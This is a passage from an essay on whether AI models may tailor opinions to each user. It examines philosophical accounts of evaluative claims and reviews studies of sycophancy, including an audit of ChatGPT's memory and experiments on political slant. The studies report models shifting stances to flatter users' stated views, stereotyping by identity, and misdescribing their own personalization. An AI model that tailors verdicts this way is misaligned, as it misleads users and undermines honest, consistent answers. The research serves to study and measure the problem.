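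This describes tailored verdicts, except for the word "false". On difficult questions such as how minimum wages affect employment, Evans and colleagues would penalize overconfident claims and allow suitably cautious ones. They would even let a system say that the Earth seems flat to it, if it adds that nearly everyone disagrees, including almost every scientist. So an assistant could tell the nurse "It seems to me that the ban should stay, though MPs were almost evenly divided" and tell the retiree the reverse, and both statements would meet their standard. They also describe a broader kind of truthfulness that includes not misleading people with true statements, but they consider it too vague to enforce.

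They propose a better tool, *truthfulness amplification*, which means asking a system follow-up questions about what it has just said. One of their examples is asking whether an independent auditor would judge that the system had been misleading in the last three minutes. The nurse could ask, "Would you have told a humanist the same thing?" That question has a correct answer even if there is no correct opinion on assisted dying. Evans and colleagues warn that people can seldom check a system's statements about itself directly, but an auditor can check this answer by posing as a humanist, because it concerns the system's outputs rather than its inner states.

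A developer could apply that test to every opinion. Evans and colleagues suggest treating "I think the sun is bright today" as a claim about the sun unless the system has clearly said otherwise, so that it can't use "I think" to excuse a mistake. "I think the law should change" may not be checkable against anything in the world, so it is sensible to treat it as a claim that the assistant would say the same to other people who asked. If it would not, it has told the user something false about itself. If the nurse then asks whether a humanist would have heard the same opinion and the assistant says yes, it has answered a factual question falsely, whatever the truth about assisted dying.

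## What an opinion claims when no answer is correct

If the nurse writes "I am a nurse" and the retiree writes "I am not a nurse", both sentences are true, because "I" refers to a different person each time. An assistant's opposite replies might be compatible in the same way. Suppose both users ask whether it would be wrong for a doctor to help a dying patient end their life, and whether a three-hour black-and-white film about a monastery is good. The assistant tells the nurse "That would be wrong" and "This film is good", and tells the retiree the opposite on both. Whether the assistant has contradicted itself depends on what those sentences mean, and philosophers have four main accounts of that.

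### Realism

Realists hold that such sentences state facts that hold whether or not anyone recognises them. Enoch, in *Why I am an Objectivist about Ethics (And Why You Are, Too)*, defends this view of morality with some simple tests. One uses a joke about a child who is glad he hates spinach, because if he liked it he would eat it, and it's yucky. The joke works because the only thing wrong with spinach is that he dislikes it. But nobody laughs when a man says he is glad he didn't grow up in the eighteenth century, because he would have accepted slavery, and slavery is wrong. Slavery would have been wrong even if he had accepted it.

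Another test is how it feels to argue. Enoch finds that arguing about whether bitter chocolate is better than milk chocolate feels like stating a preference, while arguing about abortion feels like arguing about whether people are warming the climate, where one side is right.

"That would be wrong" passes both tests. The film is a harder case. Enoch asks readers whether music they think is good, rather than just like, would still have been good if they hadn't liked it. Hardly anyone would say yes to the same question about spinach, but some people would about a great film.

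If realists are right about assisted dying, one of the assistant's two replies is false, even if nobody can find out which. Realists can still hold that neither user is at fault. *Faultless Moral Disagreement* argues that a realist can accept faultless disagreements, as long as "fault" means a fault in how people formed their beliefs. Schafer (2011), in *Faultless Disagreement and Aesthetic Realism*, argues that realism about taste is also compatible with such disagreements. The nurse and the retiree may both have reasoned well from very different lives. This doesn't excuse the assistant, because it had the same evidence in both conversations.

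Enoch adds that his tests show only what people aim to claim when they talk about morality. The way many believers talk about religion also passes the tests, but that doesn't make any religion true. So there may still be no correct answer about assisted dying, but people who read "That would be wrong" will probably take it as a claim that there is one.

### Contextualism

Contextualists hold that evaluative sentences implicitly refer to somebody's standards. "This film is good" means that the film meets those standards, and "That would be wrong" means that those standards forbid the act. The philosopher John MacFarlane notes in a review, *Baghramian and Coliva, Relativism*, that Gilbert Harman's moral relativism is a contextualist view.

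Whether the assistant's two replies contradict each other depends on whose standards the sentence refers to. In the simplest version, it refers to the speaker's, and the replies do contradict each other, since one set of standards can't both forbid an act and allow it. A defender of tailoring needs the sentence to refer to the hearer's standards, so that the reply to the nurse means "wrong by your standards" and the reply to the retiree means "not wrong by your standards".

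The usual objection to contextualism is that it makes real disagreements disappear. In *Context Dependence, Disagreement, and Predicates of Personal Taste* (Lasersohn 2005), John says on a roller coaster that it's fun, and Mary says "No, this isn't fun!" Her "No" sounds natural, but if each were only reporting their own reaction, it would be as odd as answering "I'm a doctor" with "No, I'm not a doctor!" A contextualist could say that both are talking about what is fun for their group, or for most of it. But then John could prove his point with a survey, and Mary still wouldn't agree that the ride is fun.

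In *Relativism and Disagreement*, MacFarlane (2006) extends the objection to people who never talk to each other. At ten, he said that fish sticks are delicious. He now denies it and thinks he disagrees with his younger self. In another example, two research groups that have never heard of each other reach opposite conclusions about whether an epidemic probably came from birds, and when they meet they accept that they disagree. A standard shared within one conversation can't explain either case. The nurse and the retiree also read their replies in separate conversations. If they compare phones, they will think the replies conflict, and they would be surprised to learn that "wrong" meant something different in each.

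Cappelen and Hawthorne (2010), in *Reply to Lasersohn, MacFarlane, and Richard*, complain that relativists attack a strawman. They say that ordinary people are often inclined toward naive realism, and that the impression of disagreement appears and disappears with that view. This may defend contextualism as a theory of meaning, but it doesn't help an assistant that tailors its verdicts, because users who are naive realists will misunderstand what it tells them.

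### Relativism and faultless disagreement

Relativists want to say that two people can disagree without either being wrong. Kölbel's *Faultless Disagreement* defines a *faultless disagreement* as one where one person believes a proposition, another believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake. In his example, Olivia thinks Matisse is better than Picasso, Felicity thinks Picasso is better, and both know the paintings well.

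A short proof seems to rule this out:

1. Olivia believes *p* and Felicity believes not-*p*.
2. If *p*, then Felicity believes something untrue.
3. If not-*p*, then Olivia does.
4. Believing something untrue is a mistake.
5. So one of them has made a mistake.

Kölbel replaces step 4 with the rule that it is a mistake to believe something that isn't true in one's own *perspective*, a function that assigns truth or falsity to each proposition. Olivia and Felicity can have different perspectives, so it is possible that neither is mistaken.

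Lasersohn builds this into the meaning of words like "fun" and "tasty". Ordinarily, the truth of a sentence depends on what the world is like and on the time. He adds a *judge*, the person whose taste counts. If his account also covers "good" when people talk about films, then

$$G(w,t,j)=1 \iff \text{the film suits the taste of } j \text{ in world } w \text{ at time } t$$

where 1 stands for true. *G* can be true with the nurse as judge and false with the retiree as judge. There is still only one proposition, so when she says the film is good and he says it isn't, he denies the very thing that she asserts.

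MacFarlane thinks this doesn't yet amount to disagreement. If one person says "Joe is sitting" at two o'clock and another says "Joe is not sitting" at three, the second has in a sense denied what the first asserted, but they don't disagree, because they are talking about different times. Two people really disagree about taste only if anyone who assesses their claims has to judge both by the assessor's own standard. The retiree's claim is then accurate by his standard and the nurse's is accurate by hers, but no standard makes both accurate.

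Relativism gives tailored opinions little support, though it sounds like the account most favorable to them. A faultless disagreement requires two people with different perspectives. The nurse and the retiree can therefore disagree about the film without either being at fault, but this doesn't justify one assistant in agreeing with both. If the assistant has a taste in films, the film is either good or not by that taste. MacFarlane also holds that asserting something commits the speaker to defend it against challenges or withdraw it. If the retiree showed the assistant what it had told the nurse, the assistant would have to withdraw one of the two replies.

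The assistant could instead take a perspective from which nobody's taste counts more than anybody else's. Lasersohn calls this perspective *acentric* and points out that nobody can sincerely say from it that the film is good, because without a judge the sentence is neither true nor false. An assistant that has no taste of its own and doesn't want to borrow anyone's therefore has a reason to withhold a verdict on the film.

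Philosophers disagree about whether relativism also covers "wrong". Kölbel lists moral value among the candidates, while Lasersohn leaves "good" and "beautiful" aside because they raise issues that a theory of meaning can't settle. Dreier (2009), in *Relativism (and Expressivism) and the Problem of Disagreement*, doubts that either relativism or expressivism explains disagreement as well as its supporters hope.

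### Cat food and other people's tastes

People sometimes judge by someone else's taste. Sam watches his cat sniff a new brand of food and then devour it, and says "Oh good, the new cat food is tasty." He hasn't tried it, and nobody thinks he has. Stephenson discusses this example in *A Parallel Account of Epistemic Modals and Predicates of Personal Taste*. It fits what Lasersohn calls an *exocentric* use, where the speaker judges from someone else's standpoint. In the normal, *autocentric* use, speakers judge from their own.

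In one of Lasersohn's examples, a father says that the merry-go-round was fun but the water slide was a little too scary, meaning fun and scary for his two-year-old. Lasersohn also contrasts two ways of inviting a friend to go bowling. Someone who says "Come on! It'll be fun!" is predicting that the friend will enjoy it, while someone who says "Bowling is fun" is giving only their own taste, which the friend may not share.

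An assistant could use "This film is good" exocentrically, to mean that the nurse will like it. Users may even understand it that way, because a person who calls a dish tasty normally implies that they have eaten it, and everyone knows that an assistant has never eaten a dish or watched a film. But "That would be wrong" doesn't imply any such experience, because nobody has to try something before judging it wrong. The nurse will take that sentence as the assistant's own judgement, or as a plain fact.

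Stephenson thinks Sam's sentence contains a silent "to the cat", so he hasn't changed his standpoint. In her contrasting example, Sam watches his dog eat ordinary dog food as eagerly as it usually eats table scraps. Because he knows what is in the bowl, he can't say "Oh good, that might be table scraps" to report how things look to the dog. "Tasty" can refer to another creature's taste, but "might" in a plain statement draws on what the speaker knows. If she is right, an assistant that tells the nurse "Your mother might be safe at home" can't defend itself by saying that it was speaking from the nurse's point of view. It has made a claim based on its own information, and it should say the same to anyone whose mother is in the same condition.

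### Expressivism

In *The Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms* (1937), Stevenson argued that people use moral language mainly to influence one another. Earlier theories treated "This is good" as a report of what someone likes or approves of. Stevenson said his theory differed from those as irrigating a desert differs from describing it. On his account, "This is good" means roughly "I do like this; do so as well", although "good" works more subtly than a command. For example, a mother who tells her children "we all like to be neat" knows that they don't, but hopes that saying so will lead them to like it.

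This lets Stevenson explain how people can disagree without disputing any fact. If one friend wants to go to the cinema and the other to a symphony, they have a *disagreement in interest*, in which one person favours something, the other is against it, and neither is content to leave the other's attitude unchanged.

Allan Gibbard developed the idea in his 1990 book *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings*. In his view, calling something rational expresses acceptance of norms that permit it. Calling an act wrong means saying, roughly, that it would be rational for the person who did it to feel guilty and for others to be angry. A set of norms can't both permit and forbid the same thing, so expressivists can explain why "That would be wrong" and "That wouldn't be wrong" are inconsistent, even if neither describes a fact.

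Kölbel argues that expressivists who accept this much logic can't easily avoid his proof, because it works without the word "true". It needs only the rule that if not-*p*, then it is a mistake to judge that *p*. So denying that moral claims are true or false doesn't by itself permit an assistant to make opposite ones.

If the assistant tells the nurse that the doctor's act is wrong and tells the retiree that it isn't, it expresses opposed attitudes, assuming it has anything like attitudes. Stevenson also held that asking whether something is good is a request for influence. On that view, the assistant would be influencing the nurse and the retiree in the directions they already lean.

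### When both replies can be sincere

Let *p* be "It is wrong for a doctor to help a dying patient to end their life". The assistant says *p* to the nurse and not-*p* to the retiree, without changing its mind in between. *B*(*p*) means "the assistant believes *p*".

If the assistant claims *p* outright, it is sincere with the nurse only if *B*(*p*), and with the retiree only if *B*(¬*p*). A coherent speaker doesn't believe both:

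$$\neg\big(B(p) \land B(\neg p)\big)$$

So at least one reply is insincere. The argument doesn't depend on *p* having a correct answer. People sometimes hold contradictory beliefs without noticing, and perhaps an assistant could too. It would then be sincere but confused, and its developer could hardly defend that confusion as a policy.

If the assistant claims only "by your standards, *p*", both of its replies can be true. It has told the nurse "your standards forbid it" and the retiree "your standards don't forbid it". These are claims about two different people, so the assistant can believe both. But each user has to understand the reply that way. If the nurse hears *p* when the assistant meant only that her standards forbid it, the assistant has misled her about what it was claiming.

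If the assistant is voicing an attitude, it can't both disapprove and not disapprove of the act on balance. It may have mixed feelings, or whatever a model has in their place, such as sympathy for the dying and alarm about pressure on them. If so, it should express the same mixture to both users.

| Account | What "That would be wrong" does | Can the assistant sincerely say it to the nurse and deny it to the retiree? |
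|---|---|---|
| Realism | States a fact that doesn't depend on anyone's attitude | No |
| Contextualism, speaker's standards | States what the assistant's standards forbid | No |
| Contextualism, hearer's standards | States what the user's standards forbid | Yes, if each user hears it that way |
| Relativism | Makes one claim that can be true from one perspective and false from another | Only if it judges from each user's perspective, and they know it |
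| Expressivism | Voices the assistant's disapproval | No |

### One function for every user

When an assistant gives a conditional opinion, it states explicitly that the recommendation is "by your standards". Such an opinion amounts to a function that takes a user's values and returns a recommendation. The assistant gives everyone the same function, and users get different advice only because their values differ.

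Suppose the retiree has a sister, and each of them asks the assistant whether their mother should have paid carers at home or move into a care home. They have the same mother, so the circumstances are identical. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose only two things matter: their mother's independence, meaning how far she can run her own day, and her safety. The assistant scores both options out of ten. If *w* is the share of the weight that a user gives to independence, then

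$$f(w) = \arg\max_{a}\big[\,w\,I(a) + (1-w)\,S(a)\,\big]$$

where *I*(*a*) and *S*(*a*) are the scores of option *a* for independence and safety. The retiree puts independence first, with *w* = 0.7. His sister worries most about falls, with *w* = 0.2. The scores are invented.

| Option | Independence | Safety | Total for the retiree | Total for his sister |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid carers at home | 9 | 4 | 7.5 | 5.0 |
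| Care home | 3 | 8 | 4.5 | 7.0 |

The assistant recommends carers to him and a care home to her without changing its opinion. The totals are equal when 4 + 5*w* = 8 − 5*w*, which gives *w* = 0.4. So it could send both of them the same sentence: "Carers are the better choice if your mother's independence counts for more than about 40% of this decision, and a care home is better if it counts for less." Either of them can ask what it would say to someone with the other's priorities, and the answer should match what the other read.

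New facts change the function for everyone. If their mother falls a third time and the assistant cuts the safety score for staying at home from 4 to 2, the tipping point rises from 0.4 to 0.5 for both of them. But if it gives the sister a safety score of 2 and the retiree a 6 on the same day, it is fitting the facts to the person by using a different function for each user.

The advice also depends heavily on what the user means by a value such as independence. The retiree cares about his own independence as well as his mother's. Suppose he splits his 0.7 weight equally between the two, and carers at home score 2 for his independence while a care home scores 8. The totals become 5.05 for carers and 6.25 for the care home, so the advice reverses. The assistant should ask whose independence he has in mind before it recommends anything.

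No one has weights this exact, and the scores aren't purely factual. A care home's score for independence depends partly on what one thinks independence is. The developer also has to decide which values the function accepts and whether to rule out some options, such as any move the mother refuses while she can still decide for herself. All these choices are part of the assistant's stance, so they should be the same for every user.

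### When the condition goes unsaid

An assistant could leave out the "if" and tell the sister only "A care home would be better." Whether she infers the missing condition depends partly on what she asked. Lasersohn points out that when John asks Mary on the roller coaster "Is this fun?", he wants her verdict by her own taste. By the same rule, a user who asks an assistant "Would that be wrong?" is asking for the assistant's judgement, so an assistant that answers by the user's standards without saying so has answered a different question.

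Recommendations are better suited to tailoring. "Should I move my mother?" is about one decision in the user's life, so the reply is more like "It'll be fun!" than "Bowling is fun". The sister may well assume that the advice takes her priorities into account, but she can't tell which priorities the assistant thinks she has.

These are judgements about how sentences sound, and other people may hear them differently. A developer could test them by showing users a reply and asking whether someone with opposite values would have received the same one. MacFarlane's examples suggest another check. People readily answer "Apples are delicious" with "No, they aren't", but it would be strange to answer "Apples are very pleasing to my taste buds" with "No, they aren't very pleasing to *my* taste buds". A tester could show the sister's reply to the retiree. If he wants to say "No, it wouldn't", he has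 heard the reply as an outright claim.

If Cappelen and Hawthorne are right that ordinary people often lean toward naive realism, many users will miss a condition that the assistant leaves unstated. The assistant can easily avoid this by stating the condition, as in "Since safety matters most to you, a care home looks better."

### One mother and one law

The retiree and his sister received conflicting advice about their mother, so they can't both follow it. The function returns what each person's own values favour, but not what the two of them should do together. Assisted dying raises the same problem for a whole country. A function from values to laws returns "keep the ban" for the nurse's values and "change the law" for the retiree's, but England can't do both.

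*Taking Morality Seriously*, a review of Enoch's book of that name, describes his argument that people should compromise when mere preferences conflict, but not when the conflict is moral. If two friends want to do different things this evening, neither should insist on an activity just because they prefer it. But suppose they find a stray dog, and one wants to care for it while they look for the owner, while the other wants to torture it. The first friend should hold firm, and it would be absurd to look for a compromise.

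The retiree and his sister could try carers for three months and then reconsider. The nurse, however, believes that changing the law would put frail people under pressure to die, and she doesn't see that belief as a preference to be balanced against the retiree's. When an assistant tells her that "by your standards" the ban should stay, it turns a claim about how everyone must live into a true statement about her that she already knew.

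MacFarlane suggests that people call things "funny" or "delicious", instead of just describing their own reactions, because the resulting disagreements are uncomfortable and push them towards shared standards. If that holds for "wrong" too, an assistant that tells each side that its view is right removes some of the pressure that keeps them arguing.

Conditional opinions can still help with public questions when it isn't obvious which position follows from a value. Someone who cares most about protecting patients from pressure might oppose any bill, or might accept one if two doctors and an expert panel could reliably detect that pressure. An assistant can tell both users that, for anyone with this priority, much depends on how well such checks work, and then give them the evidence. Even the nurse may learn something from this, but it doesn't answer her if she asks whether the law should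 change.

### Criticizing the user's values

An assistant that bases its opinions only on each user's values cannot say that those values are bad. If a man's standards allow him to slap his confused father to keep him quiet, the assistant should tell the man unconditionally that slapping him would be wrong.

Short of such cases, the assistant can challenge a user while working from the user's own values. If the sister gives her mother's independence a weight of 0.2 but says she would never go into a home herself, it can ask her to explain the difference. It can also correct the beliefs behind an attitude. Stevenson's friends argue about their evening by pointing out that Garbo is on at the cinema or that Toscanini is conducting the symphony. Many disagreements in interest end when people learn more about their options. If the sister thinks that falls never happen in care homes, the assistant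 should tell her that they do.

Stevenson imagines two people, one sympathetic by nature and the other cold, who disagree about public support for the unemployed and might still disagree if they agreed about all its consequences. He thinks no rational method can settle such a disagreement. The sympathetic person can still describe the sufferings of the poor so movingly that the other comes to care. Stevenson doesn't scorn this kind of persuasion, because he thinks people's characters grow through such contact. The same persuasion is more worrying when one program talks to millions of people, because few of them could influence it in return.

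How much weight the assistant's criticism deserves also depends on which account is correct. For a realist, the assistant may have noticed something the user missed, while for a relativist it may only have a different perspective. *Disagreement relativism and doxastic revision* argues that a faultless disagreement never rationally requires either party to change their view. If so, the nurse has no reason to like her film less when the assistant says it finds the film dull, but she does have a reason to think again when it says she has misjudged the risk to her mother.

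### Without knowing which account is right

Developers can't wait for philosophers to settle on one of these accounts, but the accounts have much in common. If an assistant gives users opposite verdicts without explanation, it is insincere according to realism, expressivism and the version of contextualism that refers to the speaker's standards. On the other accounts, opposite verdicts are acceptable only if users understand whose standards the assistant is using. Suppose a developer thinks it 50% likely that "wrong" refers to the hearer's standards, and expects 40% of users to hear it that way. Then the chance that an unexplained verdict has this meaning and a given user understands it is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. If the assistant writes "by your standards", the chance is close to 100%, whichever account is true.

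Stating the condition has a drawback if realists are right. The nurse may want to know whether the doctor's act is wrong, and she can't learn that from even an accurate remark about her own standards.

The right account may also differ from one subject to another. Kölbel expects faultless disagreement in some areas and not in others, so a developer could let its assistant fit film recommendations to each user and still give everyone the same answer about what is morally wrong. Wrongly treating the ethics of assisted dying as a matter of taste is more serious than wrongly treating films as a matter of fact, because the assistant will tell one of its users something false about whether a doctor should help a patient to die. The mistake about films may only waste the retiree's evening on the monastery film.

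## How much assistants' answers change with the user

An assistant may tailor its opinions to users even if its developer has no policy on tailoring. Ethan Perez and colleagues found early signs of this in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), when they gave language models political questions from people who had first described themselves. The models tended to give conservative or liberal answers depending on which way the person seemed to lean. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues traced part of the cause to human ratings. People who compared replies were more likely to prefer one that matched the user's views.

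### How ratings teach tailoring

Developers use such comparisons in *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People read two replies to the same message and pick the better one. The developer then fits a *reward model*, a program that gives each reply a score *r* so as to predict these choices, typically with the formula

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

and adjusts the assistant to write replies that score highly.

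Suppose raters compare two equally clear and accurate replies about assisted dying, and 60% of the time they choose the one that agrees with what the user seems to think. The reward model will learn to score that reply about 0.4 higher, since 1/(1 + *e*^−0.4) is about 0.60. An assistant that only maximized the score would pick the agreeing reply every time. Developers usually reduce this effect by penalizing large departures from the original model, but the assistant can still end up agreeing with users much more often than the raters' mild preference would suggest.

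Training an assistant to please raters teaches it to tailor its opinions only if messages reveal what users think. Suppose 60% of raters want assisted dying to be legal, and each approves only of replies that agree with them. If their messages give no hint of their views, the assistant can please at most 60% of them, by telling everyone it should be legal. If the messages contain hints that let it guess correctly 80% of the time, it can please 80% by fitting its answer to each person. Training then rewards it for guessing better, although nobody intended to teach it that.

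Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) note in *Framing the Narrative* that Perez and colleagues also found evidence that this kind of training can increase agreement. A model may respond to a loaded word because its training texts link that word to one side of politics, so ratings are probably not the only cause.

An assistant may also adapt its answers because its developer told it to. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment in which some participants used a chatbot whose system prompt included the instruction that "very few of your responses should be generic and universally applicable". The prompt also instructed it to personalize through content, tone or suggestions rather than by stating what it knew about the user.

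### ChatGPT before the midterms

The audit by Princeton's CITP gives the most direct evidence on a product that people use. The 160 participants told the researchers their party, ideology and voting plans, but the researchers didn't pass this on to ChatGPT, which could only infer it from earlier conversations. A browser extension then sent the same kinds of question through each person's account, including "How have the tariffs affected the country?" and a request for advice on the Texas Senate race from a voter worried mainly about living costs. Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, scored each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side) and were given no information about whether memory was on.

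ChatGPT never gives exactly the same answer twice, and two answers can differ in slant even with memory off, so CITP asked every question twice in each setting. An answer with memory and one without differed in slant by 0.12 standard deviations more than two answers without memory did, or about 0.1 points on the judges' seven-point scale. This figure measures how much memory changes the slant, so an answer that memory made more balanced would also add to it, although CITP describes the result as more partisan slant.

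With memory on, answers moved an average of 0.10 standard deviations towards the participant's own side, so answers to Democrats and Republicans moved apart by about 0.2 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve and the two groups' answers would have the same average lean without memory, a random answer to a Republican would lean further right than a random answer to a Democrat about 56% of the time, instead of 50%.

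The judges found that ChatGPT outright recommended how to vote in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. In its first account of the audit, on 9 November, CITP reported that answers with memory were 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often. In its 18 November account, it reported no substantial differences in sources or tone and attributed the slant to emphasis. CITP calls the analysis preliminary and warns that the numbers may change.

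An assistant can change its emphasis to suit a user without flattering him. Suppose ChatGPT remembers that a man in Ohio lives on a small pension, and sensibly begins its answer about tariffs with the price of groceries. If the effect on groceries makes one party's policy look bad, and pensioners like him mostly vote for the other party, the judges will record a shift towards his side. The averages can't distinguish this from an assistant that guessed his politics and tried to please him.

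Users also rarely choose what ChatGPT remembers about them. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) examined 7,051 updates to ChatGPT's memory and found that users had asked for fewer than 5% of them, while ChatGPT extracted the rest automatically. Its answer to a man's question about tariffs may therefore depend on his pension, even if he never told it to remember that he has one.

### An identity and an opinion

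An assistant's memory of a user can contain opinions, signs of identity or both, and an audit of real accounts can't easily separate their effects. Fu and colleagues separated them by using invented users. Each test began with a short news item with evidence for both left-wing and right-wing views. In one item, stricter air-quality standards had led to 22% more investment in new renewable energy projects, while factories' spending on compliance had risen by 12%.

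The researchers built 450 such items from policy dilemmas and asked 13 models for a short opinion on each. The model knew nothing about the user, or had a profile of the user's political group, or read the user's own opinion, or had both. The nine possible groups came from a Pew Research Center typology of the US public and ranged from "Progressive Left" to "Faith and Flag Conservatives". A panel of three models, two of which were also among the 13 tested, scored the replies from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right). The measure of interest was the shift from the reply to an unknown user:

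$$\Delta = \text{score with the signal} - \text{score without it}$$

All 13 models moved towards the politics they associated with the user's group, even though the user had expressed no opinion on the subject. Fu and colleagues calculated the gap between each model's rightward and leftward shifts. Group profiles produced a gap of 15.8 points in Kimi K2.5 but only 4.6 in Llama 3.3 70B. Stated opinions produced a gap of 10.3 points in Llama and −5.2 in Kimi, which means Kimi moved slightly against the user's opinion.

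The same reversal appeared across the 13 models, with a rank correlation of −0.76 between susceptibility to identity and susceptibility to opinion (−1 would mean exactly opposite rankings). Thirteen models are too few to establish a precise order, but a developer that tested Kimi only with stated opinions would miss its greater susceptibility to identity. Kimi is not independent when it moves against the user, because a model that reliably contradicts its user still bases its stance on the user's.

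When models received both the user's identity and opinion, the average size of the shift was between 3.8 and 7.1 points, compared with 6.6 to 10.5 if the separate effects had added up. Once one signal had shifted a model's answers, the other usually added little.

The opinion-driven shifts look mostly like flattery. The user's message argued for one side using only facts from the news item, so it added no evidence. Most models still moved left or right depending on which side the user had taken. The argument itself might have changed a model's answer, but Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, cite an experiment in which models agreed more with beliefs in the first person than with beliefs in the third person. A model weighing only the argument should give the same answer whoever holds the belief.

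Identity-driven shifts need a different explanation, because the model has to infer the user's opinion. When a user from the group "Committed Conservatives" expressed a left-leaning view, the answers from Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B moved right, by 6.9 and 6.8 points. This is stereotyping rather than flattery, because the answers moved toward the group's usual view and away from the one the user had just expressed. If the nurse's neighbour is also Catholic but supports the bill, a model like this might still give her the case against it.

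### Slant that looks balanced

Opinion and identity also slanted replies in different ways. When neither was present, the judges found that 18% of replies treated one position as the only defensible one and 9% left out one side's facts or arguments. A stated opinion raised these figures to 38% and 28%. A group profile raised them less, to 30% and 20%, although the replies still moved towards the group's politics. With both, the figures were 49% and 39%.

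Users are therefore less likely to notice when an answer is slanted to fit their identity than when it is slanted to fit a view they have stated. The retiree who says he supports the bill can at least check whether the reply leaves out the other side's case. If the assistant has only guessed that he supports it, the reply may mention both sides and look fair while giving more space to his.

Giving a model a firm character of its own did little to prevent such shifts when Fu and colleagues tested the approach. They had five models each play a left-wing, centrist or right-wing persona. The persona accounted for as much as 25% of the variation in the models' positions, but at most 1.3% of the variation in the size of the shift.

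In the identity tests, the models may have adapted their answers because the prompt invited them to. The system prompt told the model that it was "providing an analysis for a user whose background is provided below", asked for an opinion, and forbade any explicit mention of the user's persona or social category. A model could reasonably treat this as a request to suit the answer to that reader without saying so, and a human columnist with the same brief might do the same. Fu and colleagues checked whether it mattered that the profile was in the system prompt and the opinion in the user's message. In the two models they tested, both effects persisted when they moved each signal to the other place, so placement can't be the whole explanation, but the prompt's wording may still be part of it.

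The scores also call for some caution. Any two judges agreed closely about replies to unknown users, with rank correlations of at least 0.91. When models received both an identity and an opinion, the correlations for the shifts fell to between 0.38 and 0.76. The examples of conflict come from this condition, so the direction of the shifts is more trustworthy than their exact size.

### Guessing who the user is

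Fu and colleagues told the models which group each user belonged to, but people rarely tell an assistant this. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) studied what models infer about users from ordinary requests. They wrote 14,000 simulated conversations in which a user asked about food, drinks, hobbies and character traits. Some of these items are stereotypically associated with a group, such as beer with men or miso soup with Asian people. In only some conversations did the user start by saying who they were.

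The researchers then studied three small open models using *linear probes*, simple classifiers used here to read the user's likely gender, race, age or class from a model's internal activity. They also asked questions whose answers would reveal what the model had inferred about the user, such as a request for films that represent "people from my background".

All three models inferred users' characteristics, especially gender and race, from stereotypical topics alone. For several groups, the stereotype persisted even when the user had said otherwise. In one conversation, a user said he was a man and asked about clothing design, and Google's Gemma 2 9B came to treat him as a woman. The researchers could largely correct such errors by using the probe to push the model's internal activity towards the stated identity, which a developer with access to the model could also do.

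The experiment measured guesses about users, not political opinions, and the models are small and now old. It is still relevant to tailoring, because an assistant that fits its opinions to a wrong guess neither gives everyone the same opinion nor reflects the user's values. The retiree might spend weeks asking about his mother's biscuits and flowers, and get advice meant for a daughter because the assistant guessed he was a woman.

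Users can't easily correct an assistant's guess about them if they never see it. According to CITP, Chang and Chen (2026) found that personalization affects a chatbot's replies even when the replies don't refer directly to the personal information. Asking the assistant may not help. Neplenbroek and colleagues cite work showing that models don't report this kind of personalization when asked, and tend to describe their own reasoning inaccurately. A user who wants to know whether someone else would get the same answer would do better to compare answers with another person than to trust the assistant's reply.

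### Biographies, loaded words and premises

A model's guess about a user's gender or age matters less if the model doesn't base its political opinions on those traits. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues tested whether models' answers depend on such traits, using questions from national election surveys in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. They placed a short biography of an invented user before each question, and varied the user's ideology, race, gender, age and education to make 2,700 profiles.

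Users' ideology had by far the largest effect on answers. In the six open-weight models that Macmillan-Scott and colleagues could test, the gap between answers to liberals and answers to conservatives ranged from 0.83 to 1.48 points on a five-point scale. The gap was smaller in two closed models, Claude Haiku 5.5 (0.61) and GPT-6 Luna (0.68). Race, gender, age and education had small, inconsistent effects. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also cite a study of Brazilian politics in which many models' answers moved towards users' declared ideology, so the pattern isn't confined to English-speaking countries.

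This helps to explain the strong identity effects that Fu and colleagues found. Their profiles described political groups, and a label like "Committed Conservatives" already reveals much of what a user thinks. A model can infer an opinion on air quality from that label much more easily than from "a woman of 45 with a degree", and these models mostly didn't make the second inference. Being a Catholic nurse probably reveals more than those demographics but less than the political label. Religion was not one of the five attributes, so the results don't show how much the nurse's request for a care home with a chapel would change an assistant's answer on assisted dying.

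Some models were also more likely to answer some users than others. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave usable answers to only 59% of the biography prompts, and it failed more often for users who seemed conservative than for those who seemed liberal. A developer that prevents tailoring by having its model decline such questions should check that it declines equally often for all users.

People who say nothing about themselves can still reveal their politics through their choice of words. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues wrote pairs of questions that asked the same thing in the vocabulary of opposite sides, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Across ten models and both multiple-choice and free-text answers, the wording moved the stance by an average of 0.74 points on the five-point scale. It reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs for the open-weight models and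 4.2% for the three closed models. Nearly all of the closed models' reversals must have come from GPT-6 Luna, which changed sides in 20.9% of multiple-choice pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini did so in at most 0.9%.

Assisted dying wasn't among the ten topics, but it has the same kind of vocabulary. The nurse might type "assisted suicide" and the retiree "death with dignity", each out of habit. If the assistant leans towards "no" for her and "yes" for him, it has tailored its stance without using any profile or memory. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues point out that such phrases can carry assumptions of their own, so the two questions may not mean exactly the same thing. The assistant therefore has reason to comment on the phrase, but this hardly justifies changing its verdict.

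Questions with a built-in premise had a larger effect, averaging 1.14 points. For example, a question about immigration might mention pressure on public services or contributions to economic growth before asking about policy. Much of this change may be legitimate. In the multiple-choice version, models rated their agreement with separate statements, and someone can consistently believe both that immigration strains hospitals and that it helps the economy. In free text, a good reply addresses what the user asked, so if the nurse asks how the law could protect frail patients from pressure, the assistant should discuss pressure. But it shouldn't leave the dying person's autonomy out of its account of the debate or let the premise determine its conclusion.

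### Real conversation histories

A real user's chat history is longer and less explicit than an invented biography, and most of it is about other things. Jain and colleagues asked 38 US college students to use a chatbot as they normally would for two weeks. The students sent an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave several models these histories along with new questions, and compared the replies with the ones the models gave without any history.

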